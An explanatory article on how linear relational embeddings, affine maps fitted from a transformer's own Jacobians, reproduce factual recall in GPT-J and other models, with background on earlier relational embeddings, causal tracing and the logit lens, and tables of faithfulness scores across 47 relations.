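# Linear maps from subjects to objects in transformer language models, and what they show about reading stored facts

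## Facts, hidden states and relations as matrices before August 2023

A linear relational embedding multiplies the representation of one thing by a matrix and adds a fixed vector to get the representation of a related thing, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. The idea is older than today's language models. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues revived it in August 2023 in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, which reported that for many relations, one such map gives the same answer as a large language model for most subjects. They also found relations, such as company to chief executive, that the model completes correctly but no such map reproduces. Both results matter to anyone who wants to find out what a model has stored without relying on the text it generates.

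A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). It learns facts through training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts ordinary text well, which includes continuing "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet".

Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). The format comes from symbolic artificial intelligence, and Hernandez and colleagues trace it back to the 1950s. A triple leaves out a lot of detail (Davis also played the flugelhorn), but the format lets an experimenter collect many facts of one kind. (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba) has the same relation with a different subject and object, so the relation resembles a function that takes a subject and returns an object. To test a model on a relation, the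 experimenter writes a template with a gap for the subject, fills in one name after another, and looks at the next token the model predicts.

### One prompt through a transformer

The transformer is the neural network design behind most large language models. It first cuts "Miles Davis plays the" into tokens and looks up a vector for each, a list of a thousand or more numbers that training has fixed for that token. These vectors are the embeddings. They then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, the open model with 6 billion parameters on which Hernandez and colleagues ran most of their experiments, has 28 layers. After each layer the model holds one vector per token position, and that vector is the hidden state of the position at that layer. Each layer works by addition:

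$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what the layer's attention part adds, and $m$ is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small conventional neural network, adds. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from this equation.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of their hidden states. Each layer does this several times in parallel, with separate weights, in units called attention heads. Because attention excludes later tokens, the hidden state at "Davis" can draw on "Miles" but not on "plays the". If a prompt starts with the subject, the subject's hidden states are therefore identical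 whether the rest of the prompt is about his instrument or his birthplace. Any information about trumpets that an experimenter finds at "Davis" was computed without using the relation.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices could be combined into one, and the MLP would be a linear map.

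Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size before the next component uses it. Doubling every number in a hidden state hardly changes the normalised version, so, as Hernandez and colleagues point out, the network does not pass on changes of scale from input to output. As a result, a linear approximation may get the direction of a change right but its size wrong.

Finally, the model feeds the last layer's hidden state at the last token, "the", to the decoder head. The decoder head applies one more normalisation, then a matrix with a row for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-J. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The decoder head predicts only one token, which for "Washington" may be just "Wash", and experiments on factual recall generally count a correct first token as a correct answer.

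The two most important of these vectors are the subject state and the output state. The subject state, $s$, is the hidden state at the last token of the subject ("Davis") after some intermediate layer. The output state, $o$, is the final-layer hidden state from which the decoder head predicts the object. The network computes $o$ from $s$ and the rest of the text, $c$, which we can write as $o = F(s, c)$. The function $F$ contains many layers of attention, nonlinear functions and normalisations, and the architecture gives no reason to expect it to be simple.

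### Relations as learned matrices

Long before transformers, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) introduced a system designed to get from subject to object by a single matrix multiplication. The system represents every concept as a vector and every relation as a square matrix. Multiplying a relation's matrix by a concept's vector should give a vector closer to the correct concept's vector than to any other concept's.

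They illustrate it with arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, where counting past 9 starts again at 0. If the digits are placed 36 degrees apart round a circle, "plus 3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which can be written as a matrix. It takes the digit 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. A person could work out this layout by hand, but the system found an equivalent one by itself from 70 of the 90 possible facts, and then completed all 90 correctly. Its digits stand round the circle in a different order, so "plus 1" is a turn of about 108 degrees backwards and "plus 3" is a turn of about 36 degrees forwards, but the arithmetic is the same.

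The obvious way to train such a system is to shrink the distance between the product and the right answer. It fails, because the distance is smallest when every vector is zero. Paccanaro and Hinton instead maximise

$$G = \sum_c \frac{1}{K_c}\log \frac{e^{-\lVert R^c a^c - b^c\rVert^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert R^c a^c - v_i\rVert^2}}$$

where $a^c$, $R^c$ and $b^c$ are the subject, relation and object of fact $c$, the $v_i$ are the vectors of all the concepts, and $K_c$ is the number of correct answers to the question (a person can have two aunts). The fraction compares the correct concept with all the candidates, so the training pushes wrong answers away as well as pulling the right one in.

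Their harder test used two family trees, one English and one Italian, from Hinton's 1986 work. The trees contain 112 triples covering 12 relations, such as father, aunt and nephew. The system learned all 112 using vectors of only three dimensions, and when the experimenters held 12 out of training, it got those right too. In one case they removed every triple identifying the aunts of a boy named Colin, and the system still found both. It must have inferred what "aunt" means and where Colin belongs from the other triples. Hinton's earlier network typically made one or two errors when four triples were held out.

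The scheme had limits that also matter when the same idea appears in a language model. Some relations do not fit in too few dimensions. When Paccanaro and Hinton added multiplication and division to a number task, the two-dimensional version mapped every number to the origin under those operations, while three dimensions were enough for a perfect solution. On a real family tree of 49 people and 644 triples, most errors on unseen facts occurred because the learned matrix for "brother of" behaved like "son of the parents of", which wrongly counts every man as his own brother. They attribute this to the lack of any mechanism for binding variables, that is, for stating that the two people must differ. The method also needs a separate matrix for each relation, whose number of entries is the square of the vector's length.

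The conference version, *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, describes the ultimate aim as a system that takes in a large set of facts about a domain and infers further common-sense facts. It acknowledges that this had not been demonstrated on anything large or diverse. A follow-up, *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (2001), extended the method to trees and lists.

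Paccanaro and Hinton trained the vectors and matrices together to make relations linear. A language model's hidden states instead come from training on next-token prediction, which does not require relations to be linear. Finding linear relations there would therefore be a discovery about the model, since training could easily have produced nonlinear ones.

### Relations as fixed offsets

The first popular evidence of that kind came from differences between word vectors, which are even simpler than matrices. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) subtracted the vectors that a small neural language model had learned for individual words. The difference between "apple" and "apples" was roughly the same as the difference between "car" and "cars". Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen".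 The example closest to this report's subject is in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), where "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is nearer to "Paris" than to any other word.

So a relation might be one constant vector, the same for all its pairs, though this worked less reliably than the famous examples suggest. On 8,000 grammar questions of the form "year is to years as law is to what", the best vectors of Mikolov and colleagues gave the right word 39.6% of the time, while guessing would be right a small fraction of a percent of the time. The figure was 62.2% for verb forms and 23.9% for adjectives. On a test of semantic relations, the offsets beat the best earlier system, but their rank correlation with the reference ordering was a modest 0.275.

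An affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector, covers both ideas:

$$R(s) = W_r s + b_r$$

Leave out $b_r$ and this is Paccanaro and Hinton's scheme. Let $W_r$ be the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and it is the word-vector offset. (Much of the literature says "linear" where it means affine.)

A matrix is more useful than a constant offset when several subjects share an object. Miles Davis and Dizzy Gillespie both played the trumpet. If the same offset took each of them exactly to "trumpet", the two men would need the same vector, even though other facts about them differ. In practice the result only has to land nearer to "trumpet" than to other words, but an offset still leaves every difference between the two vectors in place. A matrix can multiply those differences by zero and keep the directions related to instruments. Countries and capitals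 pair off one to one, so an offset can fit them much more easily.

### Where the facts seemed to be, 2022 to 2023

Word vectors assign one fixed vector to each word, but in a transformer the vector at "Davis" changes from layer to layer. Researchers therefore need to know which position and layer hold the relevant information before they can look for a map from that vector to the answer. Most of what people believed about this by the middle of 2023 came from two studies.

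In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran the same prompt three times through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. In the first run they recorded all the hidden states. In the second they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which greatly lowered the probability of the correct answer. In the third they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the first run, at a single position and layer, and measured how much of that probability returned. They call this procedure causal tracing. It can show that a state restores the prediction, which is a stronger finding than a correlation between the two.

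Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the subject, after layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half. The importance of this early position was a new finding, whereas states near the end of the prompt were expected to matter because the model produces the answer there. Restoring only the MLP contributions at the subject's last token had an effect that peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The authors proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored properties of it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

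To test this, they changed a fact by editing the weights of one middle MLP layer. They treated the MLP's second matrix as an associative memory that maps a key, a vector for the subject, to a value, a vector of recalled properties. Their method, ROME, computes the small change to the matrix that makes a chosen key produce a new value. On a standard set of 10,000 questions, it made the model give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6%, so ROME's score alone is weak evidence that the fact was stored in that layer. Hase and colleagues added to this doubt in 2023, when they changed stored facts by editing weights outside the locations that localisation methods had identified.

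Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, cite that discrepancy as their motive and ask how information travels through the model. Using about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and as many for GPT-J, they blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions over a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject.

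Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to examine what the subject state contains at that point. This technique, in use since 2020, applies the decoder head to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, as though the network had ended there, and reads off the highest-scoring tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, layer 22 of GPT-J yields "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired", among others. To measure this, they gathered words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, dropped the common ones, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were on the list. At the subject's last token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Averaging the raw embeddings of a name's tokens gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Most of the enrichment depends on the early MLPs. Setting their contributions at the subject's last token to zero over ten consecutive layers reduced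 the share by about 88% on average in GPT-2, while removing attention in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

The model must still select one attribute from the many in the subject state. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top token in what at least one attention layer added at the last position. For MLP layers, the figure was 31.3%. When attention added the answer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th in the subject state on average, according to the logit lens, so attention does not just carry over the top token from that state. What it selects must depend on the relation. Geva and colleagues found part of the explanation in the weights. In 30.2% of these cases for GPT-2 and 39.3% for GPT-J, an attention head had weights that link a token of the subject's name to the answer.

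In Geva and colleagues' account, early MLPs enrich the subject, the relation then reaches the last position, and attention extracts one attribute. Meng and colleagues attribute recall to middle-layer MLPs and only copying to attention, whereas Geva and colleagues place much of the storage in lower MLPs and attention heads. Neither account should be assumed to hold for all transformers. The extraction result leaves almost a third of the prompts unexplained, the logit lens is only approximate and is worse in early layers, and, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, blocking attention at some layers cannot rule out that information crossed over in lower layers. More importantly, the evidence came from GPT-type models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLPs in those models but found that factual recall depends more on attention in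 models built on Alibaba's Qwen.

The studies do agree that by the middle of the network, the subject's last token carries a great deal of information about the subject. Results from probes also suggested this. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a classifier trained to predict a property from a model's representations. For example, a researcher could train a probe on the hidden states for a few hundred musicians, labelled with their instruments, and test whether it predicts the instruments of new musicians. Hernandez and colleagues cite earlier work in which even linear readouts recovered attributes of entities. But a probe is a second model and may learn the task from its own training data, so its success does not show whether the language model uses the information the probe found.

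The logit lens has the opposite drawback. It needs no training, but it can't take the relation into account, so it gives the same list of tokens for Joe Montana whether the question is about his sport or his university. In their 2023 paper, Hernandez and colleagues write that earlier work had established where the relational information is, but not "what computation" the model performs to resolve a relation. They proposed to take that computation, $F$, and use its derivatives to look for a single $W_r$ and $b_r$ that could replace it.

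## Fitting an affine map from the model's own derivatives, 2023

A smooth function of many variables is approximately linear near any given point, just as a smooth curve looks straight when you zoom in. Hernandez and colleagues calculated a linear approximation to the model's computation $o = F(s, c)$ at one subject and tested whether it still gave the right answers for other subjects. It might not have, because the hidden states of two musicians can be far apart.

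In the Miles Davis example, the starting point $s_0$ is the hidden state for his name, and the context $c$ includes "plays the". If we change one coordinate of $s_0$ slightly and leave the rest of the text alone, every coordinate of the output state changes slightly. The Jacobian, $J = \partial F/\partial s$, is the matrix of these rates of change, with one entry for each pair of input and output coordinates. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so its Jacobian has almost 17 million entries. Ordinary machine-learning software computes them with the chain rule, as it does the derivatives used in training.

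The first-order Taylor expansion of $F$ around Davis is then

$$F(s, c) \approx F(s_0, c) + J(s - s_0) = Js + b, \qquad b = F(s_0, c) - Js_0$$

The middle expression starts from the known output for Davis and adds the change the Jacobian predicts for a move from Davis to another musician. Multiplying out the bracket and collecting the terms that don't depend on $s$ into $b$ gives an affine map.

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, point out that the expansion assumes only that $F$ is differentiable. Transformers are differentiable, so the method produces a matrix and a vector for every relation, including those that the model computes in a highly nonlinear way. Evidence that a relation is linear therefore has to come from testing the map on subjects that weren't used to make it, not from the map's existence.

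The Jacobian also measures only the influence that passes through $s$. Later tokens can get information through attention from the state at "Miles", or from the state at "Davis" in layers below the chosen one, but the derivative holds those states fixed.

### Averaging over eight subjects

The Jacobian at Davis may reflect peculiarities of Davis. Hernandez and colleagues therefore compute it at $n = 8$ subjects of the same relation and average:

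$$W_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i, \qquad b_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i\right]$$

Each of the eight has its own prompt, which begins with the other seven as completed examples. A prompt for the sport relation might include "LeBron James plays the sport of basketball" and "Roger Federer plays the sport of tennis", and end with "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The examples make the model more likely to continue with the object rather than another plausible word.

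The main advantage of this method over a probe is that it does not train a new model. The entries of $W_r$ come from the language model's own computation, so the map can learn little about the task from labelled data. The experimenters choose a few settings by search, but far too few to store the answers.

The averages are good estimates if $F$ is nearly affine, which Hernandez and colleagues express as

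$$F(s, c) = W s + b + \varepsilon(s)$$

where the error $\varepsilon$ has a mean of zero over the subjects, and so does its derivative. An error that pushes the slope up at one subject and down at another then cancels out. If it pushes the slope the same way at every subject, averaging does not help, however many subjects there are.

The formula for $b_r$ needs slightly more than this, because it multiplies each Jacobian by its own subject state before averaging. Let $F(x) = x^2$, with examples $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, where $F$ equals 1. The slopes are 2 and −2, which average to zero, so the map is correctly a flat line. But $F(x_i) - J_i x_i$ is −1 at both points, so the map returns −1 everywhere and is wrong even for the two examples used to fit it. Relative to a flat line at 1, the error has zero mean and zero mean derivative over the examples, but its derivative rises with $x$, which makes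 $b_r$ equal −1 instead of 1. Averaging Jacobians is most reliable when the individual Jacobians are similar.

### The procedure

The whole method, including the scaling factor $\beta$ explained below, goes as follows.

1. Choose a relation and a template, and keep only the subjects whose object the model predicts correctly.
2. Draw eight subject–object pairs at random. For each one, write a prompt that lists the other seven as completed sentences and then leaves the eighth unfinished.
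3. Run the model on each prompt. Record the subject state $s_i$ after a candidate layer and the output state $o_i$ at the end of the prompt.
4. Compute the Jacobian $J_i$ of $o_i$ with respect to $s_i$, with the rest of the text fixed.
5. Average the Jacobians to get $W_r$, and average $o_i - J_i s_i$ to get $b_r$.
6. For each subject outside the eight, compute $\beta W_r s + b_r$, pass the result to the decoder head, and compare its top token with the model's.
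7. Repeat with other layers and keep the best one. Average the scores over 24 random draws of eight examples.

The "best" layer in the last step is the one at which edits computed by inverting the map succeed most often. Hernandez and colleagues chose it this way because their two main scores, for reproducing answers and for changing them, then agree more closely across relations. In GPT-J, the chosen layers range from the embeddings, before any layer has run, to layer 11 of 28.

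The map's accuracy depends heavily on which layer the subject state comes from. For "plays the sport of", the map works on states from layers 7 to 17, and then its accuracy drops sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the state at the subject's last token both holds information about the subject and predicts the next token, and that prediction dominates in later layers. They tested this by deleting the words of the relation, so that the token right after "Lionel Messi" was the object itself, his sport. Accuracy then kept improving in the later layers.

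Step 4 takes the most compute, because a full Jacobian requires one backward pass through the network for every output coordinate. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, needed about 30 minutes per relation to fit the map at a single layer. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, avoid computing the full Jacobian when they decode an answer. They need only its product with a vector, which they get by differentiating twice, and this takes a fixed number of passes regardless of vector length. Inverting the map still requires the full Jacobian.

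### Why the matrix needs scaling

The averaged Jacobian turns out to underestimate how much the output changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues measured the shortfall by comparing two quantities for pairs of subjects $s_1$ and $s_2$. The first is the real change in the output, which by a theorem of calculus equals the total of the Jacobian's effects along the straight path between the subjects:

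$$F(s_2) - F(s_1) = \int_{s_1}^{s_2} F'(s)\, ds$$

The second is the change the map predicts, $W_r(s_2 - s_1)$, measured in the direction of the real change. The real change was 2.5 times the predicted one for the sports people play, 3.1 times for the category an object belongs to, 4.2 times for capitals and 4.3 times for the birthplaces associated with names. The two would be about equal if the derivatives at the subjects were typical of the whole path.

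The one-variable function $F(x) = \tanh x$ shows how this can happen. Its curve is steep in the middle and flattens out towards −1 on the left and 1 on the right. The slope is 0.42 at both $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, but the curve climbs from −0.76 to 0.76 between them, so the line joining the two points has a slope of 0.76. The derivatives at the two examples are too small by a factor of 1.81 because the steep part of the curve lies between the examples, where no derivative was taken. In terms of the assumption above, the error relative to the line $0.76x$ is zero at both points, but its derivative is −0.34 at both, so the derivative of the error doesn't average out to zero.

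The factor depends on where the examples are. At $x = 2$ and $x = -2$ the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.07, and the factor is 6.8. So we should not expect every relation to need the same correction.

Hernandez and colleagues blame layer normalisation, which acts on both the subject state and the output state. Their remedy is to make the map steeper by a constant:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

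LRE stands for linear relational embedding. In GPT-J, the share of answers that the maps reproduce, averaged over all relations, is 0.43 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.59 at $\beta = 2.25$. The peak is broad, with 0.57 at $\beta = 1.75$ and 0.52 at $\beta = 5$. The paper uses 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J because the scores for reproducing and for changing answers agreed best at that value. This is lower than all four measured ratios. For capitals, the scaled map still predicts only about half the real change, which is often enough to put the right token first.

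Xia and Kalita tested the explanation by projecting the map's outputs for animals and their young, along with the true output states, onto a plane. They found that scaling was crucial to bringing the map's outputs close to the true states, and concluded that $\beta$ restores scale lost in layer normalisation. The projection shows that scale is lost, but it is weaker evidence about where, since other parts of the network, such as the softmax inside attention, can also flatten out as $\tanh$ does.

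The best value can also vary for a single model. Xia and Kalita also used GPT-J, but with a different collection of word pairs, and found that 7 worked best. Valer and colleagues tested values from 0.5 to 5 on two other models and four properties of sentences. Of the eight combinations of model and property, four worked best with 5, the largest value tested, and one with 0.5. They consider this sensitivity a drawback of the method because it adds a degree of freedom and makes results inconsistent.

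### Anchor and subject term

It may seem odd that scaling can change an answer at all. The decoder head normalises its input, so multiplying the entire output state by 2.25 would leave the order of the tokens almost untouched. The factor has an effect because it multiplies only one part of the map's output. Rohweder and colleagues make this explicit by writing the output as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i F(s_i) \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i (s - s_i)$$

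The first part, the anchor, is the average output state of the examples and is the same for every subject. The second part, the subject term, depends on how the new subject differs from the examples. Without scaling, the anchor outweighs the subject term, and the map returns much the same object for every subject.

Suppose, as an invented example, that we apply a map for capitals to Italy, and that the decoder head gives the two parts these scores:

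| Token | Anchor | Subject term | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 1.325 |
| Rome | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.125 |
| Madrid | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.45 |

At $\beta = 1$ the answer is Paris. The subject term clearly favours Rome, but the anchor scores Paris a full point higher. The two cities tie at $\beta = 1.25$, and at $\beta = 2.25$ the answer is Rome. The matrix already contained the right information, but at $\beta = 1$ its contribution was too small to overcome the average of the examples.

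This also helps explain the scores at both ends of the range in GPT-J. At $\beta = 0$ the map gives every subject the same answer, and its average score is 0.17 because some relations have so few objects that a constant guess is often right. When $\beta$ is very large, the anchor has little effect. Tokens that are associated with Italy but are not capitals can then rank first, which may be why scores fall again.

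Even after scaling, the subject term can be shorter than the anchor. Rohweder and colleagues measured both in OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, at $\beta = 3$. For this measurement they defined the parts differently, counting the whole added vector as the anchor and $\beta W_r s$ as the subject term. The subject term was about 0.8 times as long as the anchor for two relations about countries and 0.4 to 0.6 times as long for two about people.

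The formula of Rohweder and colleagues is not quite the one from 2023. In the 2023 version, $\beta$ multiplies $W_r s$ and leaves $b_r$ alone. But $b_r$ contains the term $-J_i s_i$, which belongs to the difference $s - s_i$. Rohweder and colleagues scale that term as well, so their added vector is

$$b_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[F(s_i) - \beta J_i s_i\right]$$

The two versions agree at $\beta = 1$. At any other value, the 2023 output includes an extra vector, $(\beta - 1)$ times the average of $J_i s_i$, which is the same for every subject. Increasing $\beta$ steepens the 2023 map around $s = 0$ and the later map around the average output of the examples.

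For $\tanh$ at −1 and 1 this makes no difference, because the midpoint of the examples is zero. Moving the whole curve three units to the right puts the examples at 2 and 4. With $\beta = 1.81$, the later formula then gives the correct values, −0.76 and 0.76. The 2023 formula gives 0.26 and 1.79. The difference between these values is right, but both are too high by the same amount. In a language model, the extra vector raises the scores of some tokens equally for every subject, and whether this does harm depends on which tokens they are.

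Hernandez and colleagues fixed $\beta$ once for each model, as described above, whereas Rohweder and colleagues chose it separately for each relation from 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5. They present this as the original protocol, but the 2023 paper states that only the layer and a setting for the inverse vary by relation. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same relation.

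### Faithfulness, and what other linear maps can do

The score used so far for reproducing answers is called faithfulness. If $D$ is the decoder head, a map is faithful for a subject when

$$\arg\max_t D(F(s, c))_t = \arg\max_t D(\beta W_r s + b_r)_t$$

that is, when the token $t$ with the highest score is the same whether the decoder head reads the model's own output state or the map's. The faithfulness of a map is the share of subjects for which this holds. The comparison covers the entire vocabulary, so the map has to find "trumpet" among all of them rather than pick it from a list of instruments.

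Faithfulness measures whether the map's top answer matches the model's, even if the model is wrong. A map that copied the model's mistakes would therefore be perfectly faithful, though Hernandez and colleagues excluded such cases by testing only on subjects for which the model answers correctly. Faithfulness also doesn't depend on confidence. If the model gives "trumpet" a probability of 90% and the map gives it only 30%, they still agree as long as "trumpet" is the most likely answer in both.

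Hernandez and colleagues tested whether simpler maps could match the average of 0.59. They compared theirs with four alternatives, and it had the highest faithfulness in all four categories of relation (factual, commonsense, linguistic and bias).

Applying the identity map to the subject state is the same as using the logit lens. Its score was low and did not match the fitted map's, which rules out the possibility that the answer was already the top token at the subject. If it had been, the model would not have needed the relation to select it.

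Translation adds a constant vector, the average of $o_i - s_i$ over the examples, as in word-vector arithmetic but with hidden states. Its low score means that a constant vector is not enough for most relations and that the map also needs the matrix.

Hernandez and colleagues conclude from these two results that both the matrix and the added vector are needed. The results support only the need for the matrix, because the identity map and translation both lack it, and neither tests the matrix without the vector. Xia and Kalita later ran that test in GPT-J. The vector mattered a good deal for relations of meaning and general knowledge, where the matrix alone reached 40% faithfulness, against 61% for the full map. It mattered little for relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, where the matrix alone reached 90% and the full map 95%.

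The third alternative is a linear regression, which fits a map from subject states to output states using the same eight examples. It has a severe handicap because the differences between eight subjects span at most seven directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, so the data contain no information about the other 4,089. A single Jacobian covers every direction, though only for small changes. The comparison therefore shows that having eight subject–object pairs does not guarantee that a linear method will succeed. It does not show how well a regression would do with thousands of pairs.

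More data would probably help. Valer and colleagues trained a linear probe to match a model's answers to questions about sentences, such as their tense or language, using about 6,500 to 8,000 sentences for each property. The probe found linear structure that the Jacobian map missed, and the map came close to the probe only on whether a statement was true. The comparison was uneven, since the map needed a different prompt and had five examples, while the probe only had to choose from 2 to 20 possible answers. Still, it means that a low faithfulness score can result from a failure of the Jacobian approximation and doesn't prove that no linear map exists.

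For the last comparison, Hernandez and colleagues applied their map to the subject's raw embedding, the vector it has before the first layer. This tested whether the map relies only on hints in the name, such as that someone called Giovanni is likely to speak Italian. Faithfulness was low, so the map mostly depends on information that the early layers add. But for the gender of a first name and the year of a president's election, the search over layers selected the embedding as the best input. This is unsurprising for gender, because the name itself is nearly all the evidence there is.

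### Number of examples and wording

Hernandez and colleagues could fit at most eight examples on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card with GPT-J. For most relations, the scores level off after five examples, so Valer and colleagues used five. More examples reduce random variation between draws but cannot remove an error they all share, such as the missing scale.

The wording of the template made little difference. Hernandez and colleagues fitted new maps for several phrasings of four relations:

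| Relation | Phrasings | Faithfulness in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 4 | 0.84 to 0.87 |
| Athlete to sport | 3 | 0.78 to 0.81 |
| Person to occupation | 3 | 0.41 to 0.46 |
| Adjective to superlative | 2 | 0.92 to 0.93 |

These differences are all smaller than the variation between random draws of examples. A relation that works poorly with one phrasing also works poorly with the others, so the choice of phrasing does not explain the low scores for occupation. But each phrasing had its own map, so the test does not show that a map fitted to one phrasing would work for another.

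Valer and colleagues saw larger effects with their trained probe when they asked which language a sentence was in. Writing the question in Spanish or Italian, instead of English or Chinese, lowered the probe's agreement with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by 12.5 points on average. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, only Italian made a difference, of 6.7 points. The robustness to wording seen in GPT-J may therefore not hold for every model and kind of question.

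Each prompt has seven completed examples before the subject, so attention can carry information about the relation into the subject state. A map fitted to such states might rely on that information instead of reading a general representation of the subject. To check, Hernandez and colleagues fitted the maps on the full prompts, then applied them to subject states from prompts that contained only the subject's name. The maps did about as well on these states.

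The settings chosen by search call for more caution. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues try 36 combinations of layer and $\beta$ and report the best, judged on the same subjects used for the final score. They acknowledge that the result is an in-sample estimate, which will tend to be too high. The problem is worst for relations with few subjects. Of the 24 countries in their data for capitals, eight serve as completed examples in the prompt and eight more supply the Jacobians, so the reported faithfulness of 87.5% means seven right out of the remaining eight.

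## Which of 47 relations the maps reproduce, and which they do not

GPT-J's average faithfulness of 0.59 comes from relations with very different scores. For adjectives and their comparatives, such as "big" and "bigger", the map gives the model's answer 98% of the time. For companies and their chief executives, it does so 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues measured this on 47 relations with 11,089 facts, which they divide into four categories:

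| Category | Relations | Facts | Facts GPT-J gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 |

The bias relations are stereotypes, such as the gender people associate with an occupation. Six of the factual relations come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the other 20 come from a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for their editing experiments. Hernandez and colleagues wrote the 21 relations that are not factual. Some relations have only 19 facts, while the largest, which links people to their mothers, has 994.

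Hernandez and colleagues test the maps only on subjects for which the model gives the correct answer, so only the facts in the last column count towards the scores. GPT-J correctly names the capitals of all 16 countries outside the eight examples, but only about 183 of 986 mothers and 90 of 290 chief executives (the text of the paper gives 69).

Because of this filter, a failed map doesn't mean that GPT-J lacks the fact. The prompt contains the company's name but not its chief executive's, so unless GPT-J was right by chance, the answer came from its weights. The failure means only that this attempt to replace the model's computation with one affine function of one hidden state didn't work. The computation may be nonlinear or use other tokens and layers, or there may be a good affine map that the eight Jacobians don't recover.

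The filter also makes the sample selective, so the score for chief executives covers only the 31% that GPT-J gets right. The filter removes some correct answers too, because the dataset lists only one object per subject, and a fruit can have several colours.

### Scores in GPT-J

Here are twelve of the relations, each with its number of distinct objects (the range) and the approximate number of facts that pass the filter. Hernandez and colleagues plot a random-guess level for each relation but don't print the values, so the last column gives the chance of picking the right object at random from the range. Always guessing the same object can do better than this if that object is very common.

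| Relation | Range | Facts tested | Faithfulness | Blind pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 60 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 61 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 16 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 244 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Person to university | 69 | 41 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Landmark to continent | 5 | 798 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Product to company | 30 | 366 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
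| Company to headquarters | 163 | 316 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Pokémon to its evolution | 44 | 29 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 183 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| Person to father | 968 | 206 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 90 | 0.06 | 0.003 |

The paper's headline result is that a map recovers the object for a majority of subjects in 48% of relations. "Majority" is misleading, because the 48% figure matches a threshold of 60%. Of the 46 relations with a published GPT-J score, 22 (48%) score above 0.60 and 31 score above 0.50. The 47th relation, from university degrees to gender, has no score, apparently because GPT-J got fewer than eight of its facts right.

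The 48% also depends heavily on which relations the dataset includes. All six scored bias relations are above 0.60, as are five of the eight commonsense relations and four of the six linguistic ones, but only seven of the 26 factual relations are. For stored facts, it is fairer to say that the maps work well for about a quarter of the relations and at least half the time for 13 of the 26.

Twelve of the 22 relations that score above 0.60 have fewer than 30 test facts, including capitals and all the bias relations. But small test sets don't account for the high scores overall, because ten of the 24 relations with at least 30 test facts (42%) also score above 0.60, close to the 47% for all relations.

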